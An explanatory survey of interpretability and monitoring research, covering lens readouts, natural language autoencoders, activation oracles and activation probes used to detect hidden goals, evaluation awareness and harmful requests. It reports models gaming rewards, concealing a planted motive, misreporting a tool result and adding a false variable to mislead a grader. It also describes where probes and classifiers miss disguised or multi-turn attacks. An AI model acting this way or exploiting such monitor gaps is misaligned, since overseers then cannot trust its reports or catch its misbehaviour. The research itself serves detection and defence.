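One model had learned to cheat on programming tasks, and the cheating had spread to other kinds of misconduct. The researchers gave it 40 ordinary coding requests, made it begin each reply with "I", and counted words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" in the lens readouts at that point. These words were common in the misaligned model's readouts and practically absent from a normal model's. They already appeared after the model had read documents about cheating but before it had practised any, and later safety training reduced them without removing them. The lens showed no sign of the problem on requests unrelated to code.

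The second model had a hidden aim of exploiting supposed biases in the reward models that developers use to score responses during training. For instance, it added chocolate to recipes. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its readouts even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?", but never in the comparison model's readouts. The logit lens showed neither word when the researchers applied it to the misaligned model.

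Nanda is impressed by the second result and much less by the first, since general misalignment of that kind is probably easy to detect. Training a model on a narrow subject also tends to make it represent that subject all the time, so an aim that arose gradually during normal training might show up much more weakly. The researchers also knew which words to count, but an auditor looking for an unknown aim would have to pick "bias" out of a list of mostly words like "assistant" and "chat".

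For evaluation awareness, the words are easier to choose in advance. Gurnee and colleagues built a score from the strength of "fictional" and "simulation" relative to 100 unrelated words. When they rewrote test prompts to look more like real use, the score for Opus 4.6 fell in all 11 sets of tests, clearly in eight. However, only 12 of 16 sets of tests scored higher on average than real coding sessions, so the score cannot reliably distinguish tests from ordinary work.

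### What a list of words leaves out

Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring the J-space is enough to catch misbehaviour. A model that has practised a harmful behaviour often enough might carry it out automatically, the way it handles line breaks, and the concepts involved might never appear in the lens. The findings also suggest that teaching a model what it would say if asked to reflect could influence its J-space.

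The lens also has no vector for a concept that takes more than one token to write. "Blackmail" shows up only as "black", and "prompt injection" as two separate words. As a partial remedy, the researchers had Claude write passages that lead up to a chosen word without using it, and averaged the activations at the point where the word would come next. This "template lens" can read "blackmail" as one concept. When the model was asked the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping the lens's vectors for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed the answer from Russian to German. But like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the model's eventual answer instead of an intermediate step, and someone has to choose its vocabulary beforehand.

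Even with a larger vocabulary, the lens would not show how the concepts in a list relate to one another. In the blackmail test, "threat" could mean that the model is under threat or that it is considering making one. The same problem arose when Gurnee and colleagues gave the lens to an AI investigator and asked it to check 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 had represented in six transcripts. In four of the transcripts, it did about as well as an investigator with a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in sentences. In a fifth, the model had given an even number when asked for an odd one, after seeing that even numbers earned a reward. The lens returned "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", and the investigator could not tell from these words whether the model suspected a test. The investigator with the lens scored 4.5 out of 10 and the one with the autoencoder scored 10,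 though the comparison favours the autoencoder because the researchers had taken the correct answers from its sentences.

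## Reading activations as sentences with natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in a few short paragraphs of ordinary text. Unlike a word list, the description can include how concepts are related, but these additional claims give it more ways to be wrong. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Slava Chalnev independently developed a similar method.

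### Teaching a model to answer questions about activations

Earlier methods trained language models to read activations by asking them questions with known answers. *LatentQA* trains a decoder, a language model that receives a target model's activations and a question about them. To make a training example, researchers might instruct the target model to act like a pirate, record its activations during a conversation and ask the decoder what tone the target model uses, which they already know from the instruction they wrote.

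In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained decoders, which they call activation oracles, on a wider mix of about a million examples. They added yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, and a task in which the decoder predicts the words just before or after the ones the activations came from. In one test, the target models had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

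Oracles are less reliable on other tasks. They often guess wrong, and their training doesn't teach them to express doubt. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an oracle that read a model's activations just before the model answered A or B scored 0.55 at predicting the answer, where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists hallucination and vagueness among the remaining problems and proposes partial remedies, such as giving the oracle activations from several layers.

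The oracle can also produce a plausible answer from the question alone, such as "yes" when an auditor asks whether a model represents its user as Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give more weight to a description that mentions Russian without any prompting.

### From activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder needs no known answers, because its training checks each description against the activation itself. It consists of two models that both start as copies of the target model:

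- The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of one token in a fixed prompt, and writes a description.
- The reconstructor reads only the description and outputs a vector ĥ, its estimate of the activation. It keeps the target model's layers only up to the one that h came from.

Training adjusts both models to minimise the reconstruction error:

loss = average of |h − ĥ|²

The researchers first rescale every activation to length 1. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained, where h̄ is the mean of all activations:

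fraction of variance explained = 1 − loss ÷ (average of |h − h̄|²)

Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and the squared distance from each activation to the mean is 0.5. If the reconstructions are (0.8, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.8), each has a squared error of 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13, and the fraction explained is 1 − 0.13 ÷ 0.5 = 0.74. A reconstructor that returned the mean for every text would score 0.

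Plain copies of the target model can't do either job. The verbalizer writes nonsense when given a middle-layer activation in place of a token, because it has never received that kind of input. Training therefore starts with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 is given snippets of text and guesses which features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the guesses. After this stage, the reconstructions typically explain 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations. Claude is given only the text, so the verbalizer learns at this stage to imitate guesses about what an activation contains.

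The verbalizer and reconstructor are then trained further with reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those with a lower reconstruction error more likely. The reconstructor learns from the new descriptions at the same time. A penalty for drifting far from its starting point helps keep the verbalizer's text readable. After training, the autoencoders for three Claude models explained 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance. In some early runs without a warm start, this fraction rose even as the text degenerated into gibberish.

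The method takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, raising the score from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. The verbalizer then writes about 500 tokens per activation, so covering every position in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. Auditors can use the method on selected passages, but a developer could not use it to monitor everything a model does.

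In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried to save compute by averaging the activations from neighbouring positions and describing the average. This worked well for detecting invented facts, because the signal was present throughout the invented passage, but badly for finding secret words, which were readable mainly at one position, the start of the reply.

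### Two cases from the Opus 4.6 audit

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic, Spanish or another language. In one transcript, the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka, but that word did not seem to cause the switch. Descriptions of activations from before the word already referred to Russian, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They then counted language names in the descriptions for five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. The language of the reply appeared persistently, long before the reply began, while other foreign languages hardly appeared.

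The model seemed to be searching for slight signs of the user's "real" native language. It could have learned this if someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the responses in the original language. The researchers later found such examples in the training data.

In the second case, the user asked the model to run code to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the code tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had already worked out 491 before it called the tool, and relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this account. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was reading the problem, and its attention drew on them more strongly than on the tool's result.

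The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model misreported the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues infer that the model registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. This inference is weaker than the first because the graph does not test it.

In both cases, the descriptions led to a hypothesis that the researchers could check by other means. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, question how much the autoencoder contributed. They wrote accounts of the behaviour in all four case studies, leaving out the causes, and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from the account alone. Hindsight may have made the causes easier to guess, since the researchers already knew them when they chose which facts to include. Still, the cases are only weak evidence that the autoencoder finds causes an auditor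 could not have thought of without it.

In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro, a kind of automated script, during a training task that prohibited macros, and added a variable stating that it had not used one. The descriptions called this a way to mislead a grader, although the model had written nothing about a grader. Anyone who read the script could see the false variable, so the descriptions mainly added evidence of its purpose.

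### Measuring unspoken evaluation awareness

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the descriptions to measure how often Opus 4.6 recognises a test without mentioning it. In one run of the blackmail test, the model refused to blackmail anyone and did not mention a test, but a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

There is no direct way to observe what a model believes about its situation, so the researchers had no correct answers to compare the descriptions with. They instead made three changes that ought to raise or lower the belief, and checked whether their measurements followed:

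1. They compared transcripts from 16 sets of tests with transcripts of ordinary use.
2. They steered the model towards or away from evaluation awareness, using the difference between its activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and on a matching control prompt.
3. They had Claude rewrite test prompts to look more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for instance, became a casual message from someone who had just analysed a compound in the lab.

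For each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses and obtained a description at each one. A second model graded whether each description referred to a test, and a single positive was enough to flag the transcript. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds some of the rates:

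| Transcripts | Flagged as aware of a test |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| a test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Claude Code sessions inside Anthropic | 4% (2 of 50) |
| conversations on claude.ai | under 1% |

Both flagged Claude Code sessions were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 sets of tests, and in seven of those the model never mentioned being tested. Steering moved the rate in the expected direction on all six sets of tests where the researchers tried it both ways. More realistic prompts lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all 11 sets, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

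The percentages depend heavily on how many tokens are sampled. If tokens were independent and only 0.6% of them had positive descriptions, sampling 50 tokens per transcript would flag 26% of transcripts, and sampling 100 would flag 45%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the percentages only to compare one set of tests with another.

The descriptions may reflect how the text looks rather than what the model believes. The verbalizer is a copy of Opus 4.6, and some descriptions named SWE-bench, so it may have recognised the benchmark's format from information in the activation even if Opus 4.6 was not treating the task as a test. The first and third comparisons can't rule this out, because both change the text. Steering is better evidence because the prompts stay the same, but it only shows that the descriptions respond when steering adds or removes awareness of being tested.

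The measurement can also miss awareness of being tested. On the blackmail test, the descriptions flagged fewer transcripts than the model's own statements did. Fifty tokens rarely include the short passage where the model mentions a test, and even descriptions of tokens near that passage gave no sign of it. An auditor should therefore not conclude that the model was unaware just because the descriptions don't mention testing.

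### An auditing contest with a planted motive

To measure whether the descriptions help in a full investigation, the researchers reused the model that the Jacobian lens had also exposed, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models. After training on invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 such biases, it had learned to act on 47 of them and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded only if it established that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases; finding the odd behaviours alone did not count.

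Without access to the training data, auditors won 12% to 15% of the time with the natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, because they had features for individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but not for the general idea of reward-model bias. When the auditor could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, it often found them almost immediately, and the natural language autoencoder did not help further.

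The ratio makes the result look more impressive than it is. The researchers trained the autoencoder at a layer where earlier work had already located the relevant concept. Autoencoders trained at a later layer produced no mention of reward models. The researchers had also revised the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals.

Third, the verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already held the invented study. Given an activation from a chocolate recipe, it could have produced the mention of "known reward model biases" from its own weights, even if the activation contained nothing about them. That would weaken the claim that the method reads activations, though an auditor would still learn something true about the model.

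### Why a false description can pass

A description scores well on reconstruction if the reconstructor can recover the activation from it, even if the description is false. Suppose the verbalizer writes "Mexico" whenever an activation represents Japan, and "Japan" whenever it represents Mexico. If the reconstructor learns the same swap, it recovers both activations, and the loss is as low as it would be with true descriptions. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make the general point that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. They compare this to chains of thought, where people treat text that a model has learned to produce alongside a process as a report on that process.

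False claims are common in practice. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the share of the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims that the text supported:

- 64% of claims about the theme
- 28% of claims about a person, place or other entity
- 24% of claims about a specific detail

Most of the false claims were related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims that recurred at several positions were more likely to be true, so the researchers look for recurring themes and distrust details. These figures cover only claims about the input, which anyone can check against the text. Auditors most need claims about what the model was computing, but nobody can measure the error rate of those claims in the same way.

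The same study used the small model Qwen2.5-7B to test how much of the truth in an autoencoder's descriptions comes from the training itself. The experimenters trained one autoencoder normally. For another, they asked Claude to make every statement in the warm-start descriptions false.

| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
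| Variance explained at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders reconstructed activations almost equally well, although one's descriptions contained hardly anything true. Even in the normal run, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. The most likely explanation is that most of the useful information was in the last paragraph of each description, which quotes the final token. Claude usually quoted that token correctly even when told to lie, and an autoencoder trained on last paragraphs alone explained 67% of the variance.

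Reinforcement learning does remove some kinds of false statement. When the experimenters ended every warm-start description with a demand that Carthage be destroyed, the demand disappeared within 100 training steps, presumably because it took up space and carried no information. A false statement that varies with the activation is harder to remove, because the reconstructor can learn to use it. The results for Qwen probably overstate the problem for larger models, since the Opus 4.6 autoencoder made true claims far more often. Yet that autoencoder explained only 0.61 of the variance, less than either of the smaller models' autoencoders, so the reconstruction score doesn't show which descriptions are more accurate.

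### Hidden codes and single claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for codes by rewriting the descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. If word choice or punctuation carried hidden information, paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points or translating it into French should destroy that information. All three changes lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. This is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording. But the exchange of "Japan" and "Mexico" would survive translation into French, because the false meaning carries the information.

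*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found codes of this second kind in small artificial settings where the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs of ordinary training, the verbalizer and reconstructor came to rely on false statements. Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbalizer's output. The share of these false statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements kept their effect. The false statements had therefore worked mainly as a code between the two models that were trained together. It is unclear whether this also happens in large models, where nobody knows the true content, but auditors could make the same replacement there.

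One possible way to check a single claim in a description is to delete it and measure how much worse the reconstruction becomes. In Anthropic's tests, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. Dingeto instead replaced claims with false alternatives, using a published autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. Of 1,517 specific claims, only about 2% noticeably affected the reconstruction when altered. The true share is probably higher, because when a topic was known to be present in a control test, the method detected it only 28% of the time. Even so, the reconstruction score evidently depends much more on a description's general subject than on its details.

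### Steering with an edited description

The reconstructor turns text into activations, so researchers can also edit a description and observe what the change does to the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Descriptions at the end of that line referred to a rabbit, and the model went on to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference to the model's activation at the line break:

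new activation = h + α|h| × Δ ÷ |Δ|, where Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original)

The model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" once the steering strength, α, was high enough, but the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd. Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6.

Adding a direction for "mouse" might make any model write "mouse", whether or not it had planned a rhyme. A second experiment avoids this problem by using the prompt that offers Opus 4.6 a reward for even numbers when the user wants an odd one. Without steering, the model almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference. It then gave odd numbers much more often, and random directions had a smaller effect. The edit contained no odd number, so the direction must have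 affected something earlier in the model's decision. However, the behaviour was fragile and did not recur in the public version of the model.

Both experiments show that the reconstructor can turn a change in a description's meaning into a change in the model's behaviour. They support the claims the researchers edited, about the rabbit and the reward, but not the many other claims in the same descriptions.

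### Whose knowledge is in the description?

A description could also be accurate without revealing anything about the model's internals. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether LatentQA decoders and an older method that needs no training convey privileged information, meaning information available from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs. On a standard benchmark of factual questions, a decoder that read the activations of Llama 3.1 8B answered 64% correctly, and so did the same language model when it received the input text instead of activations. The benchmark therefore can't show that a decoder has read anything beyond the input.

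Next, they tested whether a decoder could report knowledge that only the target model had. They taught the target model invented facts about fictional people, then gave it a person's name and asked the decoder about that person. When the names and facts were entirely made up, the decoder answered no questions correctly. When the names were realistic but the facts were assigned at random, its answers matched what one would expect from the name more often than what the target model had learned.

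In a final test, they taught the invented facts to the decoder but not to the target model. A decoder that faithfully read the target model's activations should then have found none of these facts, but the LatentQA decoder gave the invented answer to 12% to 45% of questions, depending on the topic. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, because each question had at most ten possible answers. The higher scores suggest that the decoder was reporting what it had learned in its own training.

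Karvonen, Chua and colleagues replied with their own version of the test. Their activation oracles had never seen the invented facts. On open models, the oracles answered about 14% of open-ended questions correctly, compared with 5% for an untrained reader. On Claude Haiku 3.5, they answered 35% correctly. The prompt contained only a name, so the oracles could not have produced these answers by repeating it.

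Later tests of natural language autoencoders also found information that was not in the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) took verbalizers trained on four ordinary models and applied them to activations from copies that had learned to conceal a secret word. Without further training, the verbalizers named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of the altered copy and used a natural language autoencoder to describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the copies.

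Secret words are easy to detect, though, because training a model to hide one word makes that word conspicuous wherever it does not belong. Bazzani and Mossing tried less artificial tasks, asking Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a piece of prose or the native language of an essay's author. Under almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, the model did better with a few descriptions of its own activations than with the text itself. The descriptions evidently contained information that the model could not readily produce when asked. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the autoencoder adds less on this kind of question when a stronger model is available.

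Most of these results concern what an activation contains, but *Would this change your answer?* tests whether descriptions help to explain why a model did something. In one case, Gemma 3 27B claimed in 26 of 30 attempts that a short function returned numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts.

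They collected thousands of such experiments and asked an AI predictor to judge, from the original transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, whether the change would alter the behaviour. Access to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder did not improve its predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that altered the behaviour. Auditors would normally follow up a description by intervening on the model, which the predictor could not do. The result is therefore a fair test of the descriptions as explanations, but not of their value as a source of hypotheses.

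More training may not make the descriptions better at identifying what caused a model's answer. In one of Bazzani and Mossing's tests, a grader used descriptions to judge whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. The grader's accuracy stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and none of their changes to the method raised it. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

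They had more success in reducing false claims, which they did by adding a reward for statements that a second model could verify. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague, because vague statements are rarely false. Applying it only for a short period at the end made the descriptions more accurate without making them vague. The reward covers claims about the text and its likely continuation. Claims about the model's inner state are neither rewarded nor penalized, because the second model cannot check them.

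## Monitoring running systems with probes on activations

Natural language autoencoders take too much computation to run on every conversation, so developers monitor running systems with probes. A probe detects only a property that the developer chose beforehand, such as whether a text asks for help with a cyberattack, but it adds almost no computation because it reads activations that the model computes anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate monitor would take about 8 billion.

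### From labelled examples to a score

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They collected prompts labelled as harmful or harmless, ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on them, and saved its activations at one layer in the middle of the model. The simplest probe they tried is linear. For an activation x, it calculates

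z = w · x + b

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of the activation, and b is an offset. The score z can be any number, and the second line turns it into an estimated probability, p, that the text is harmful. With w = (2, −1) and b = −1, the activation (1.5, 0.5) gives z = 1.5 and p = 0.82.

Training adjusts w and b but does not change the language model. The loss is −ln p for a harmful example and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one, so it is largest for confident mistakes. In the example above, the loss is 0.20 if the text is harmful and 1.70 if it isn't.

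The choice of harmless examples affects what a probe learns to detect. If they were all recipes and holiday plans, a probe could separate them from the harmful examples by detecting computer security in general, and it would then flag the ordinary work of security professionals. Kramár and colleagues therefore included harmless security questions, such as how the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax worked. Examples like these break the correlation between topic and harm, but only for the topics they cover.

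### Combining the scores of many tokens

The probe scores every token, but the developer needs one decision about the whole text. The obvious method, averaging the scores, can miss a harmful request in a long prompt. Suppose the request takes up 50 tokens that score 4 each, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 1.5, which looks harmful. With the same request in a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the average is about −1.

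Taking the highest score avoids this problem, but it makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts. If one harmless token in a million gets a very high score, a harmless prompt has a 0.1% chance of setting off the alarm at 1,000 tokens and a 63% chance at a million tokens.

Kramár and colleagues found both failures in practice. They trained most of their probes on short prompts only, then tested them on prompts that surrounded a request with computer code, up to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens:

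| How the probe combines scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average with learned weights | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest scores only | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest weighted average over any 10 tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Average with learned weights, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

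The learned weights depend on the activations, so the probe can weight some tokens more than others. They helped little on long prompts until training included such prompts, which took 22 times the resources. Averaging over short windows and taking the highest average worked nearly as well without the extra resources. Tests on short prompts alone would have made the plain average look adequate.

Anthropic's probes work under a further constraint, because they run while the model is writing and may have to stop it halfway. In training, Cunningham and colleagues average the score over the last 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't set off the alarm. In use, they replace this with a moving average that needs only one stored number:

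new average = α × current score + (1 − α) × old average

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old scores fade.

Labels are also harder to use because each one covers a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would label the shared paragraph harmful once and harmless once, pushing the probe towards a probability of 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's loss in proportion to e^z, where z is the token's averaged score. A token with a score of 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless with almost no increase in the loss. Averaging and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both reduced it most. Probes that read all the model's layers also worked better than those that read only some.

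### Thresholds and base rates

An alarm needs a threshold, and the right threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Kramár and colleagues gave a false alarm on an ordinary request a weight of 50 and a missed attack a weight of 5. Suppose one threshold flags 1% of ordinary requests and misses 10% of attacks. Its weighted error is

(50 × 1% + 5 × 10%) ÷ 55 = 1.8%

A stricter threshold that flags only 0.2% of ordinary requests and misses 16% of attacks has a weighted error of 1.6%, so it scores better despite missing more attacks. Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on harmless security questions a weight of only 2 in the final scoring because they considered an occasional mistake there acceptable.

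Weighting ordinary requests heavily makes sense because attacks are rare. For example, a probe might screen 10 million conversations, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful, and flag 90% of the harmful ones and 0.1% of the rest. A more resource-intensive check then examines every flagged conversation and keeps the flag on 95% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
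| All conversations | 1,000 | 9,999,000 |
| Probe flags | 900 | about 10,000 |
| Second check keeps | 855 | about 100 |

The first-stage probe wrongly flags just one harmless conversation in a thousand, but only about one in twelve of its flags is correct. After the second stage, about nine in ten of the remaining flags are correct. The second stage uses more compute, but it runs on only about 11,000 of the 10 million conversations.

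This calculation assumes that the two checks err independently. But the 10,000 false cases are not a random sample of harmless conversations, because the probe has already wrongly flagged each one. If both checks react to the same superficial signs, the second might also flag 20% of these false cases, and only 30% of the final flags would be correct. A tendency to miss the same harmful conversations does less damage, because the second check never sees the 100 that the probe missed.

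### Two systems in use

Google has put probes based on this research into public versions of Gemini. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected had a weighted error of 2.6% on the test sets, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to do the same task and 3.7% for the smaller Flash Lite. The probe cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as the language models. Choosing a better way to combine scores improved the results about 13 times as much as training each probe from 100 random starting points and keeping the best.

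They also tested a cascade with two thresholds, which lets prompts with low scores through, flags those with high scores, and sends the rest to a language model. With Flash as the language model, the cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. But the error bars are wide, and most of the differences between the better systems fall within them.

A probe can have a low weighted error and still miss many attacks, because attacks have a low weight. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that unfolded over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to disguise them. Flash missed 14% and 21%. No probe was best on every kind of input, and Kramár and colleagues conclude that none of the methods comes close to resisting a determined attacker. They studied only users' inputs, not the model's outputs.

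Anthropic's system protects against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version, from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate language models to check inputs and outputs. It raised the refusal rate on real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Cunningham and colleagues describe a later version, in which a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores every exchange as it happens. If the score is high enough, a classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weights.

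Over a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The probe's many false alarms are acceptable because they lead only to another check. The whole system needs about one-fortieth of the computing power of a single Haiku-sized classifier run on every exchange.

These figures are also relevant to the independence assumption. At most about 1% of the exchanges that the probe escalated ended in a refusal, so the two stages together discard false alarms about as well as the second check in the example. Cunningham and colleagues measured independence more directly for attacks and found that the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, probably because the probe uses different information. As a result, combining the probe with a classifier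 stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers.

Even a refusal rate of 0.05% can include many mistakes. At that rate, 10 million exchanges would produce 5,000 refusals, and if only 1,000 of the exchanges were harmful, at least 4,000 refusals would be wrong. The real share of harmful exchanges could be higher or lower.

Testers spent more than 1,700 hours and about 198,000 attempts trying to defeat the system. They found one serious weakness, which Cunningham and colleagues define as an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. No attack worked on all eight. Testers of the previous generation had found 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, they would have found about four in the newer system, with about a 12% chance of finding at most one. The newer system is therefore probably more robust, and it certainly uses less computation.

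### Detecting reward hacking

In both systems, the probe looks for harm that a careful reader could usually find in the text. Developers also want to detect misbehaviour by the model itself, which the text may not show. A common kind is reward hacking, in which a model gets a good grade without doing the task as intended, for example by finding the answer key. According to Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, reward hacked in 50% to 96% of their attempts at three common tests for AI agents.

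These figures depend on a broad definition. Goodfire's examples include copying a solution from memory, which most people would call cheating when the instructions forbid it. They also include recognising that a task is an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests, but a model could do both and still solve the problem honestly.

To find a signal of reward hacking, Goodfire wrote simple code examples and compared the model's activations on two groups of them:

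r = average activation with hacking − average activation without hacking

The score for any other activation x is r · x. Computing r takes only two averages, with no search that could settle on an odd combination of entries. But r contains every systematic difference between the two groups, including any unrelated to hacking.

Goodfire therefore looked for the internet texts with the highest scores. One described manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests rather than in ordinary use. Another described a system that turned aerial photographs into maps and cheated by hiding information in an almost invisible signal. Neither text resembles the code examples, which is good evidence that the direction represents something general, like gaming a measure, rather than a quirk of the code.

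The direction responds to cheating as a subject, since the score is high when a model reads internet passages about cheating manufacturers, even though the model itself is not cheating. This supports a weaker claim than Goodfire's conclusion that models "know" when they are reward hacking. A high score during a task could mean that the model represents its own action as cheating, has noticed that the task is easy to cheat on, or is considering a shortcut that it will reject. Telling these apart would require tasks where the model declines an obvious opportunity to cheat. If "know" also means that the recognition influences what the model does, one would have to change the activation along r and observe whether the behaviour changes.

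Goodfire reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch reward hacks that monitors reading the chain of thought miss. If so, a developer could use the probes as an alarm, to pause a training run while a hack is in progress or to find the faulty tasks that invite hacking. The probes add little when a hack is visible in the output, as when a model rewrites the tests it is supposed to pass, because an ordinary program can check for that. They would be most valuable for subtle hacks, but developers have the fewest labelled examples of those.

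Sleeper agents are models that behave well until a trigger appears. In a post about them that predates Goodfire's work, Anthropic suggested that it may be very hard for a deceptive model to avoid representing deception, which would give probes something to detect. Detection would be difficult if the model's reasoning had led it to represent its behaviour as acceptable, because there might then be no representation of wrongdoing to find.

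### Sparse autoencoder features as detectors

A detector built from sparse autoencoder features can be a single feature or a small linear classifier that takes the strengths of several features as input. Because each feature has a label, the detector could show why it raised an alarm, which a probe's weights don't. It might also need fewer examples than a probe if one of the features already matches the property of interest.

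Two tests of classifiers on sparse autoencoder features had disappointing results in 2025. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compared them with ordinary methods on more than a hundred classification tasks, under conditions in which features ought to help: few training examples, very unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. Features sometimes did better on a particular task, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not reliably improve the results. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of request, while classifiers on autoencoder features generalised less well. The team then gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

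These results arise partly because an autoencoder computes its features from the activation, so the features can't contain information about the text that the activation lacks. They usually contain less, because the reconstruction is imperfect. Features can therefore help only by putting the information in a more convenient form, and a linear probe trained on enough labelled examples learns a suitable form from the activation.

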